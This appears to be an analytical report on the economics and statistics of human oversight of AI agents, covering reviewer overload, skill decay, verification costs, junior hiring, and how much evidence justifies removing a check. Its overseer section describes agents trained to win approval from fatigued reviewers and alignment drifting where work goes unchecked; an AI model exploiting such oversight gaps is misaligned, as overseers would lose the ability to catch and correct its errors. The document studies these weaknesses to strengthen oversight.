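In Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, agents produced far more than people could review. The study recorded six agent hours for every employee hour, and meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of sessions. About 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

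Many employees can no longer read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that reading a week's output from one person's agents would take that person 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2.4% of the output, and checking code takes longer than reading it.

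The agents also do little to help people choose what to look at first. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, connects this to an old problem in automation research, that machines lack a good model of what the people around them are doing. When all requests seem equally pressing, urgent ones wait behind trivial ones, so the average wait understates the harm from a long queue.

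The 80% figure is less worrying than it sounds. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses little or no computing power, while a waiting employee is still paid, so it makes sense for agents to wait for people rather than the reverse. The idle time also appears to include hours when employees have gone home. An agent that finishes at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. has waited 15 hours even if no reviewer was overloaded.

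The other measures have limits too. Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, explains that the count of agent hours excludes waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. The meta-work figures come from an automatic classifier applied to 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and they measure a share of sessions rather than of working time. Anthropic did not publish the raw data. The company also tripled in size within a year, which would have changed how people worked even without agents. The most important limit is that the data come from a single company, which makes the agents it studied.

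One result suggests that reading so little has not yet done obvious damage. The researchers compared code agents wrote with code the same people wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to Park, people later deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates. This is encouraging, but people reverse only the errors they find. The result is also weak evidence about the longer run, when the company's reduced hiring of junior engineers could affect who can review code.

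### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer needs to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, and they lose that practice when an agent does it for them. They are left with a stream of approvals, nearly all routine, which encourages quick and habitual judgement. When something unusual goes wrong, the overseer is out of practice and has lost track of what the agent was doing.

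The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in training. Developers often count approvals as successes when they train and evaluate agents, so if tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could produce agents that are better at getting their approval.

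As evidence, they cite research on loss of skill, on people's tendency to accept wrong automated suggestions, and on reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. They also cite developers' accounts that supervising an agent is dull. Much of this evidence comes from chatbots or other kinds of automation. It makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't establish how far the detection rate d falls after a reviewer has spent six months approving agents' work. People also don't always defer to machines. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants lost accuracy mainly by trusting their own judgement too much.

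The most direct evidence on agents comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers who had used agents at work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and some assumed that the agent would follow its plan. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so these habits may not be typical.

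A firm should want efficient oversight, since a perfect check usually costs more than it saves. A reviewer's reliance on test results is a more serious problem than imperfect checking. If the tests catch 80% of errors and the reviewer approves whatever passes, the reviewer catches none of the remaining 20%. The firm then pays for a review that adds no protection, although its records still show a test and a human approval for every change.

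Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a plan they have to keep track of. The February figures suggest that people adapt to some extent, by moving from approving to interrupting. But they could adapt to the volume of requests and still lose the skill to judge them. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which leaves much less time to practise without it.

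### What would keep reviewers alert, and what it costs

Passi and Singh list four things an overseer needs: knowledge of what the agent can do, a view of what it is doing, control over how it works, and the ability to intervene in time. They think the usual approach to oversight is wrong to start with the last. Builders tend to provide ways to intervene because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of the agent's work. Without the other three, the person answering the prompt is mostly guessing.

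Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help. Passi and Singh cite an example in which five cooperating agents worked out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh want builders to show a few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act. A fruit-fly researcher checked an analysis of leg movements this way, by looking at a plot of the left and right legs, which should move in alternation. The plot takes seconds to read but can't reveal every mistake, and it would still look plausible if the agent shifted every label by one video frame.

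They also ask the firms that deploy agents to give overseers enough time, training and authority, to secure access to records after an incident, and to arrange oversight above the level of the individual user. These measures cost money and would move some responsibility back to the people who choose and configure the agents.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a longer list of remedies. Some change how reviewers approve actions, such as by having them record their own answer before they see the agent's, or by grouping related actions so they can judge them together. Others change the job, through breaks, rotation and regular practice doing the task without AI. They also suggest that firms choose reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

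Most of these remedies reduce the number of approvals a reviewer can handle. If a reviewer spends a tenth of the day practising without the agent, capacity falls from 20 requests an hour to 18. When 15 requests arrive an hour, the average time to clearance rises from 12 minutes to 20. When 19 arrive, the reviewer can no longer keep up. Firms will therefore find it hardest to protect their reviewers' skills when the reviewers are busiest, so a firm probably has to cut the number of requests before trying other remedies.

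Planting known errors among the requests is one of the cheaper remedies, and it measures the problem directly. If the shop slips 50 wrong refunds into the queue and reviewers catch 35, it can estimate the detection rate d at 70%. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes two and a half hours and costs $75. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. Reviewers who expect to be graded on planted errors may learn to spot mainly those.

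### Paying for a sign-off that catches nothing

If the shop plants 50 errors and its reviewers miss them all, d is close to zero, and so is the loss the sign-off prevents. The shop should then keep it only if

V > c + cost of delay + cost of wrongful rejection

where V is the value of everything else the approver supplies.

V can be large where an approver makes a real decision. For example, someone has to decide whether to refund a customer whose guarantee has just expired, and the shop would need that person even if its agent never made a mistake. This justifies sending exceptions to a person, but not every refund above $200.

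Accountability is worth paying for too, but it rarely requires an approval for each action. The shop could put one employee in charge of the refund policy, the agent's limits and a monthly check of 100 random refunds. At $30 an hour, the check would cost $150 a month, compared with $1,500 for the current sign-off. That employee could also change the rule that let the $640 refund through, which someone approving individual refunds probably couldn't do. Some firms will have to keep individual approvals because the law requires a person's involvement.

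V can also be negative. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong but inattentive reviewers reject only 0.1%, the error rate in the shop's records is one-twentieth of the true rate. The shop might then rely on the reviewers' approvals to raise the agent's limit to $5,000. Colleagues may also take less care if they believe someone is checking.

Before dropping a failing sign-off, a firm should check whether it would work at a lower volume. Take a reviewer who handles 19 actions an hour at $3 each and, through fatigue, catches only 10% of errors. With a 2% error rate and a $500 loss per error, the firm pays $57 an hour to prevent $19 of losses. If the reviewer handled only five actions an hour and went back to catching 70% of errors, the firm would pay $15 to prevent $35, even if it chose the five at random. It would do better still by choosing the five most likely to be wrong, or the ones it could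 not undo.

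## Whether people able to check will become scarcer

Giving reviewers less to check helps only if they know the work well enough to judge it. People mostly gain that knowledge by doing the work, and agents now do much of what beginners used to do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a February 2026 working paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu, is the main formal argument that people able to check AI's work will become scarcer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Its premise is that the cost of having agents do a task is falling fast, but the cost of checking whether they did it right is not.

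### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In the model, the cost to automate a task is

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

where knowledge includes both public knowledge and a firm's own records. A firm hands a task to agents when this cost falls below the wage of a person who could do it.

The cost to verify is what it costs to establish whether a piece of work is right:

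cost to verify = wage × feedback latency / experience

Feedback latency is the time until the true result of an action becomes known. It can be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. A firm's verification budget is the most it will pay to check a task, and the firm leaves the task unchecked if checking costs more.

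Suppose the wage is $100, experience is 10 on some scale, and the budget is $50 per task. Each day of latency costs $10, so the firm can afford to check tasks with a latency below five days. If experience falls to 6, each day costs about $16.70 and the limit drops to three days.

Spending on checks can fall when each check becomes more expensive. Suppose the firm has four tasks, with latencies of one, two, three and four days. At first it checks them all, for $10 + $20 + $30 + $40 = $100. After experience falls, each check costs two-thirds more, and the firm can afford to check only the two quickest tasks, for a total of $50. The model therefore implies that the need for verification will grow, but not necessarily spending on it.

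Catalini and colleagues multiply a wage by the whole latency because whoever vouches for the work remains responsible until the result is known. On slow tasks, they argue, a firm is mostly paying an expert to bear risk. That describes a venture capitalist fairly well, but the shop's employee needs three minutes to check a refund whether the customer would complain tomorrow or next month. The formula also combines the price of a check, c, with the loss L from errors that get past it, and a firm deciding whether to hire a reviewer needs to keep those separate. For ordinary office work, the formula probably makes slow tasks look more expensive to check than they are. A quick review of such work may catch very little, though, which would show up as a low detection rate d.

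### Ten tasks in four zones

The two costs divide tasks into four zones. The numbers below are for an invented firm with ten equally important tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 3 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 4 tasks |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 2 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 1 task |

Matching a refund to an order at the online shop would be in the safe industrial zone. Choosing a supplier of coffee grinders might be in the runaway risk zone, because an agent can choose one in minutes but the shop may not learn for two years which grinders break. Repairing a returned grinder by hand is artisan work. Deciding what sort of business the shop should be in ten years is probably in the pure tacit zone, at least for now.

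Agents can do seven of the ten tasks cheaply, and people can afford to verify five. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, as a share of all tasks, the measurability gap, which here is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. This understates the problem because agents can't do two of the five verifiable tasks cheaply. The share of all tasks that agents can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check is 0.4. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure.

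Firms still use agents in the runaway risk zone because doing so saves wages immediately, while the losses come later and may fall on someone else. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for experts where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to let agents work unchecked elsewhere.

They also model what happens to the agents. Alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how closely agents' behaviour matches what people intend. Oversight raises it and the gap lowers it, until it settles at

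alignment = oversight effort / (oversight effort + drift sensitivity × gap)

Drift sensitivity is how quickly agents' behaviour departs from people's intentions where nobody can check it. If people devote 0.2 of their time to oversight, drift sensitivity is 1 and the gap is 0.2, alignment settles at 0.50. If agents then become able to do all ten tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify only four, the gap widens to 0.6 and alignment falls to 0.25. To get back to 0.50, people would have to spend 0.6 of their time on oversight, three times as much as before. If they stopped overseeing agents altogether, alignment would decay towards zero for as long as any gap remained. This is the strongest form of the lasting-cost view of oversight, because people have to keep overseeing agents however much they have done already.

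### Juniors who don't learn and experts who train their replacements

The fall in experience from 10 to 6 comes from what Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop. Experience builds up through hands-on work or deliberate practice, and fades over time. It settles at

experience = (time on hands-on work + time on practice) / rate of fading

If people spend half their time on hands-on work and their experience fades by 5% a year, it settles at the equivalent of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 years of full-time hands-on work. If agents take over enough work to reduce that share to 30%, experience settles at 6 years. Spending the freed 20% of their time on practice would keep it at 10.

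The paper argues that courses alone can't replace the work. A junior who works beside an expert learns which few details matter and sees unusual cases that textbooks leave out. The paper cites research on robotic surgery, where trainee surgeons had to find unofficial ways to learn after automation changed the work.

The loss is slow. With these numbers, experience would fall from 10 to about 9.1 after five years, and would take 14 years to fall halfway to 6. An industry could stop training beginners for a long time before it noticed a shortage of people who can check, and rebuilding would be about as slow.

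The other loop, the codifier's curse, affects people who are already experts. When an expert corrects an agent, the recorded correction adds to the knowledge that makes the task cheaper to automate. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 900, computing power is 1 and knowledge is 8. Automating it costs $112.50, which is more than the $100 wage. If a year of expert corrections raises knowledge to 10, the cost falls to $90 and agents take over the task. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their knowledge, but any one expert who does so loses the fee to a competitor with similar knowledge.

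It is less clear that this loop makes checkers scarce. Turning an expert's corrections into software reduces demand for that expert, which is bad for the expert but isn't a shortage of experts. The same records can make checking cheaper. If the shop turns its reviewers' corrections into a rule that compares each refund with the price of the damaged item, it needs fewer reviews as well as fewer reviewers. Catalini and colleagues advise firms to collect records of failures and outcomes because these shorten feedback latency. Their core model omits the codifier's curse as a feedback to keep the mathematics manageable, so they don't work out which effect is larger.

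### What has happened to early-career hiring

The missing junior loop starts with the testable claim that AI reduces the amount of work beginners get. As their main evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% fall in employment, relative to other workers, among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where they mostly use it to assist with work. Catalini concludes from such signs that "the ladder is breaking" (quoted in Murray, *Seeing real value from AI*).

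In technology, at least, the drop in entry-level hiring may instead reflect a correction after companies hired too many people between 2020 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that the share of new graduates landing jobs at seven of the largest American technology companies had dropped by more than half since 2022. According to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025), SignalFire considers the correction a major driver of this decline. The timing supports that explanation, since the decline began before agents could do much of a junior engineer's job.

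Cheap money doesn't fully explain the decline, however. The study behind the 16% figure also compared workers within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, and still found a large decline among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs. But a firm that corrected its overhiring mainly by taking on fewer junior programmers could produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

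Other data show a weaker effect. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, TechInformed reported. They found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations had fallen by about half a percentage point, or 14%, but found no similar effect for people over 25. State of AI, a site that summarises such research, notes that the economists called the result "barely statistically significant". The slowdown seems to come from less hiring rather than layoffs, though People Matters mentions that young people may also have chosen different careers or gone back into education.

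As of July, McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June. This is reassuring about jobs in general, but it has little bearing on the supply of future checkers, because a graduate who manages a restaurant instead of becoming a junior accountant still counts as employed but doesn't learn to check accounts.

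Treating these studies as independent confirmations would overstate the evidence, because they cover overlapping periods and use the same broad idea of exposure.

 

### Anthropic's junior hires

At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares, and that the company tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before. If the technical staff also tripled, every 100 technical employees became 300, and the number of juniors among them rose from 21 to 42. The company would then be training twice as many beginners, with about six senior colleagues for each junior, up from about four.

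Whether twice as many juniors would be enough depends on what they will later have to check. They would be plenty if the need for checking grew with the number of customer complaints, for example, but far too few if it grew with the agents' output.

The timing suggests an effect of AI more clearly than it does in the industry-wide data. Job postings for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, long after the period of low interest rates ended. Over roughly the same period, the number of code changes each engineer submitted rose to 5.1 times its December level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. Wilmers and colleagues report that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Junior staff numbers also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work.

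Most managers did not report hiring fewer people, though, and a company that triples in size has other reasons to prefer experienced staff. It has little time to train anyone, and a famous employer can attract people who already know the work. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, does link the change to AI. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he says the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". On this account, experienced researchers used to need large teams to run experiments, but Claude now runs them, so companies skip entry-level hires.

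The company sells agents, so it may also benefit if people read these figures as showing that agents can replace junior engineers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing.

Taken at face value, the figures support the start of the missing junior loop at one unusual firm, but they don't measure whether anyone there is getting worse at checking. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now emphasise autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical expertise, which suggests that the firm values something like the model's "experience". But people have to develop judgement about code somehow, and Anthropic had already raised the question of how to maintain expertise and mentoring in an earlier study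 of its staff.

### Where the model's result comes from

Part of the scarcity in the model follows from how it defines verification. When a check becomes measurable, for example because a test can perform it, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, the part of work that agents can do. Verification is whatever people still have to judge for themselves. If the shop replaced all its refund reviewers with one reliable rule, most people would say that verification had become cheaper. In the model, refund checking would now count as execution, and the remaining verification would depend on scarce people as much as before.

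A firm's budget depends on how many hours of judgement are left over, and the definition doesn't show whether that number is growing. The argument has some substance because feedback latency is real. No test today can reveal whether a grinder will break in two years, although a good stress test might come close. But the paper provides no evidence from actual tasks that the leftover part will grow, and the claim needs it.

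The widening gap also results largely from how the formulas are set up. More computing power lowers the cost to automate, but the basic formula for the cost to verify does not include computing power. The paper also assumes, rather than derives, that people do less hands-on work as agents improve. This is plausible, and the hiring data offer some support, but a firm that expanded enough could give its juniors more hands-on work even as agents did a larger share of the total.

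Wages and verification budgets are also inputs, which Catalini and colleagues say they do not solve for, and both could easily change. In the first example, the latency limit fell from five days to three when experience fell from 10 to 6. Raising the budget from $50 to about $83 would restore the five-day limit, and a firm would have reason to pay that if its agents were doing more valuable work. The model also uses the same budget for every task, whereas a real firm would pay much more to check a $5 million contract than a $5 refund.

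The wage matters even more, because it can reverse the result. In an extension, the paper lets experts' wages rise faster than their experience. If the wage equals the square of experience, it is $100 when experience is 10 and $36 when experience is 6. The fall in experience then raises the latency limit from five days to 8.3, because less experienced checkers are so much cheaper. If scarcity instead pushed the wage up to $150, the limit would fall to two days. The formula uses "experience" for both one checker's skill and the skill available in the whole economy, so it doesn't distinguish hiring a cheaper, less skilled checker from a shortage of skilled ones.

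High wages would normally also attract people into the work. If experienced checkers became much better paid, more graduates would accept low pay to learn the trade, as apprentices do, and some schools and firms would sell the training. That could take a decade, so a shortage is still possible, but a model with fixed wages can't show how long it would last.

None of the model's quantities come from data. With a drift sensitivity of 1, alignment fell from 0.50 to 0.25 as the gap widened. With a drift sensitivity of 0.01, it would fall from 0.99 to 0.97, which most firms would barely notice. Nobody has measured drift sensitivity, so the model shows the direction of the effect but not whether it is large enough to matter. The paper sketches its extensions and leaves their full treatment to a later version.

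Finally, in the model, each kind of task is either affordable to verify or not. Firms have options in between, such as checking a sample, which Catalini and colleagues accept is inevitable as agents do more work. Where a fixed-size sample is enough, the need for experts doesn't grow with the agents' output, so scarce expertise is mainly a problem where errors are rare and very costly.

### Whether AI makes checking cheaper

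The opposing argument is that AI will lower the cost to verify along with the cost to automate. Software that summarises what an agent did, or runs a realistic trial of its plan, can reveal a mistake long before its effects appear. If such tools halve feedback latency, a checker with experience of 6 can handle tasks that used to have a latency of up to six days, which more than makes up for the fall in the limit from five days to three. For some work, checking is already far easier than doing. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest example, and the paper adds protein folding, where scientists can test a predicted structure without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

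MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) says the time a person needs to check work is "fixed by biology". The paper it describes is less absolute. It recommends tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect, and it presents AI as a way to train experts faster, through simulated cases and rapid feedback that could give them years of experience in months.

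Training of this kind would help, but someone has to pay for it, because a junior who practises on old refunds doesn't earn the shop money while learning, as one who processes real refunds does. Catalini and colleagues also see a limit to it. If software can simulate a task perfectly, agents can learn the task from the same simulation, so practice is most useful on work that people will soon not need to do. For a good deal of other work, a simulation is probably realistic enough to teach a person but not to train an agent to do the work alone, since people often learn from far fewer examples.

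Some evidence suggests that agents need less correction than they used to. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Debugging partly involves fixing errors, so agents may be making fewer of them. But people may also have missed more errors, or used the tool more for other work, since running code, analysing data and writing documents all grew. The finding is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the cost of checking.

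Having AI do the checking is the quickest way to lower the cost of verification, but according to the paper it creates false confidence. In the paper's formula, the cost of AI checking falls as computing power grows, and a firm uses either a person or an AI, whichever is cheaper. But an AI checker may share the agent's blind spots, so the paper multiplies drift sensitivity by a penalty "much greater than" 1.

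Whether AI checking helps depends on the size of the penalty. In the case where the gap is 0.6 and alignment is 0.25, if AI checkers reduce the measured gap to 0.2, alignment would rise to 0.50 without a penalty, stay at 0.25 with a penalty of 3, and fall to about 0.17 with a penalty of 5. AI checking therefore helps in this case if the penalty is below 3 and does harm if it is above 3, but the paper doesn't estimate the penalty. Its formulas also don't specify whether the penalty applies to the measured gap or the true one. If it applies to the true gap of 0.6, AI checking can only do harm, because the formula leaves out the errors that AI checkers catch.

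The reply from Catalini and colleagues seems too pessimistic. Models do share many mistakes, but a second model that catches only some errors still leaves fewer than no second model. It does harm when a firm relies on it too much, for instance by dismissing a person who would have caught what both models miss, or by giving the agent riskier work because the checks find few problems. The reply is therefore a good reason to keep some checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, but a weaker reason to expect that AI can't reduce the total amount of human checking.

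### What a shortage would do to one firm's checks

A shortage of good checkers would raise the cost c of a check and lower its detection rate d. The check that catches 70% of errors prevents $7.00 of losses per action and costs $3.00 in wages and $0.70 in delay and wrongful rejections. Reviewers' wages would have to more than double before the firm should drop it. If wages stayed the same but less experienced reviewers caught fewer errors, the check would stop being worthwhile once the detection rate fell below 37%. If wages rose by 50% and detection fell to 50%, the firm should also drop the check, because it would cost $5.20 and prevent only $5.00 of losses.

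A firm can see higher wages on its payroll, but a lower detection rate is harder to notice because the agent looks more accurate when reviewers catch fewer of its errors. The firm could then cut its reviewers further when it is less able to tell whether it needs them.

By the same arithmetic, training reviewers is worth paying for. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 70% prevents another $2.00 of losses per action, so a firm that checks 10,000 such actions a year could spend up to $20,000 a year on practice for its reviewers without losing money. But a trained reviewer can leave for a competitor, which then benefits from training it didn't pay for. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend less on training than it is worth to all firms together, and to rely on others to hire juniors.

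## How much evidence justifies removing a check

If good reviewers become scarce, firms will want to know which checks they can safely remove. A check catches errors and shows how often the agent makes them. The rule for deciding whether a check is worth its cost includes only the benefit of catching errors. But a firm can't apply that rule without a current estimate of the error rate p. For many tasks the check is the only source of that estimate, so a firm that stops checking has to keep using its last one.

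### What a small sample preserves

The number of errors a firm catches is proportional to the number of actions it checks, but its knowledge of the error rate grows much more slowly. If it checks n actions at random, the margin of error on its estimate, at 95% confidence, is about

margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

so checking a quarter as many actions only doubles the margin. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Each uncaught error costs $300, and each check costs $3 and catches every error it meets.

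| Actions checked | Cost of checks | Errors caught | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $30,000 | 200 | 2%, give or take 0.3 points |
| 2,500 | $7,500 | 50 | 2%, give or take 0.6 points |
| 400 | $1,200 | 8 | 2%, give or take 1.4 points |
| 100 | $300 | 2 | 2%, give or take 2.8 points |

Here a check pays when the error rate, p, is above 1%. A sample of 2,500 is enough to establish that it is, so the firm should check everything. If a better model then lowers p to 0.2%, checking everything would cost $30,000 to prevent $6,000 of losses. The firm can switch to 400 random checks, which will find two errors or fewer in most months. If p went back to 2%, the sample would contain about eight errors on average, and two or fewer in only about one month in 75. The smaller sample costs 4% as much as checking everything, and although the firm no longer catches nearly all the errors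 it used to, it can still tell when to resume full checks.

The sample has to be random. A firm that sends people only the cases its agent is unsure about, as in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, learns nothing about the agent's confident mistakes unless it also sends a few of the confident cases. Complaints can't replace the sample, because a customer who is owed $320 will write to the shop about receiving $160 but probably not about receiving $640.

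### The rule of three

The margin formula is useless when a sample contains no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Statisticians use a different calculation for that case. If the error rate is p, the chance that n independent actions contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

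n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n

After n actions without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run of n actions with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

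*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that has already removed a check. Because it is short of heart-monitoring beds, it puts low-risk patients in ordinary ones, and after six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. Their risk of cardiac arrest is probably low, but by the rule of three it could still be as high as 3%.

The rule also gives a firm a target. A clean record of n reviews limits the rate of errors that reviewers catch, p × d, to 3/n. The firm should drop the check once p × d × L is less than the total cost per check, so the clean record it needs is

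n = 3 × L / total cost per check

For the check that costs $3.70 in all and guards against a $500 loss, that is about 405 reviews, or about 4,050 if the loss is $5,000. Collecting the record costs n times the cost per check, which comes to 3 × L, here $1,500 or $15,000, regardless of the check's price. Because the record is clean, none of those reviews prevented a loss.

A firm might reasonably stop checking sooner. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% limit as the estimate, to be conservative, can backfire in later decisions. The firm can instead start from a range of plausible error rates, update it with the record, and use the average. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it should drop the $3.70 check after about 134 clean reviews instead of 405. If it starts with another standard assumption, which gives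 more weight to very low and very high rates, 67 are enough. Neither assumption describes what a firm believes about an agent it has already tested, so the paper recommends using prior knowledge, such as how similar systems have performed. This approach seems right for a $500 loss, but the 95% limit is a better guide than the average where one failure could ruin the firm.

A firm with many agents also has to allow for luck. An agent with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 actions without a mistake. If a firm tries out 20 such agents and stops checking any that complete 100 actions without a mistake, it will on average stop checking one, even though that agent still has a 3% error rate. People who switch on automatic approval after a few hundred sessions make a similar inference, usually without counting anything.

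### A hundred acne patients

On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that examines photographs of adults' faces and prescribes acne treatments. The system can prescribe only approved creams and similar low-risk topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan for reducing oversight. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. Finally, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

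Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a single physician at first, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches the company's account on the two physicians and the monthly 10%.

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the rate of serious reactions is below about 3%. If there are still none after 500 patients, the rate is below 0.6%. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would put the final limit at 0.5%.) A limit of 0.6% would be poor evidence for a heart drug, but it is more reassuring for an acne cream. When choosing what to test, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is likewise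 more reluctant to allow pilots in which a mistake could do serious or lasting damage, and it asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs zero serious adverse events, 95% agreement with physicians and written approval from the state. The rule of three doesn't fit the agreement target, which allows some failures. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. Not every disagreement is the AI's mistake, though, because physicians also disagree with one another, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to a measured rate of disagreement between human reviewers.

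The state also requires zero missed "hard stops", cases that the system must block or pass to a person, such as a pregnant patient or one with severe acne. For this requirement, n is the number of patients who should have triggered a hard stop. If the first 100 patients included only five such cases, and the system handled all five correctly, it could still be missing up to 45% of them in general. The company's medical adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could supply many more examples of hard stops, but they can't reveal side effects unless patients used what the system recommended.

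The amount of evidence in the final stage depends on how many patients use the service. With 1,000 patients a month, a 10% sample gives 100 reviews, and a month without errors puts an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. With 100 patients, it gives ten reviews and an upper bound of about 26%. Reviewing a fixed number of cases each month would provide more information while the service is small and take less work once it is large. Utah also requires severe adverse events to be reported to regulators within 24 hours. Such an event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back physician review of every case. A state that can restore a check this quickly can remove it on weaker evidence.

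### 275 million miles

The same arithmetic makes it hard to gather enough evidence about failures that are rare and severe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only putting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were as safe in that respect.

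The programmer Derek Jones calls the 400-year estimate "just silly", because a manufacturer can put far more than 100 cars on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the time estimate, but the required mileage stays the same. The manufacturer would have to put 100,000 cars on public roads before knowing whether they were safe enough, and pay for 100,000 people to sit behind the wheel during the test.

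AI agents also accumulate experience quickly, but a firm still has to establish that each action was right. Suppose a mistake could cost $1 million, for example by destroying a customer's database. If each check costs $3.70, the firm would need about 810,000 reviews with no mistakes before dropping the check, at a total cost of $3 million. At 1,000 actions a day, that would take more than two years, and the firm will almost certainly have changed its model by then. A shorter record is weak evidence, because an agent that causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions has about a 95% chance of getting through its first 500 without one.

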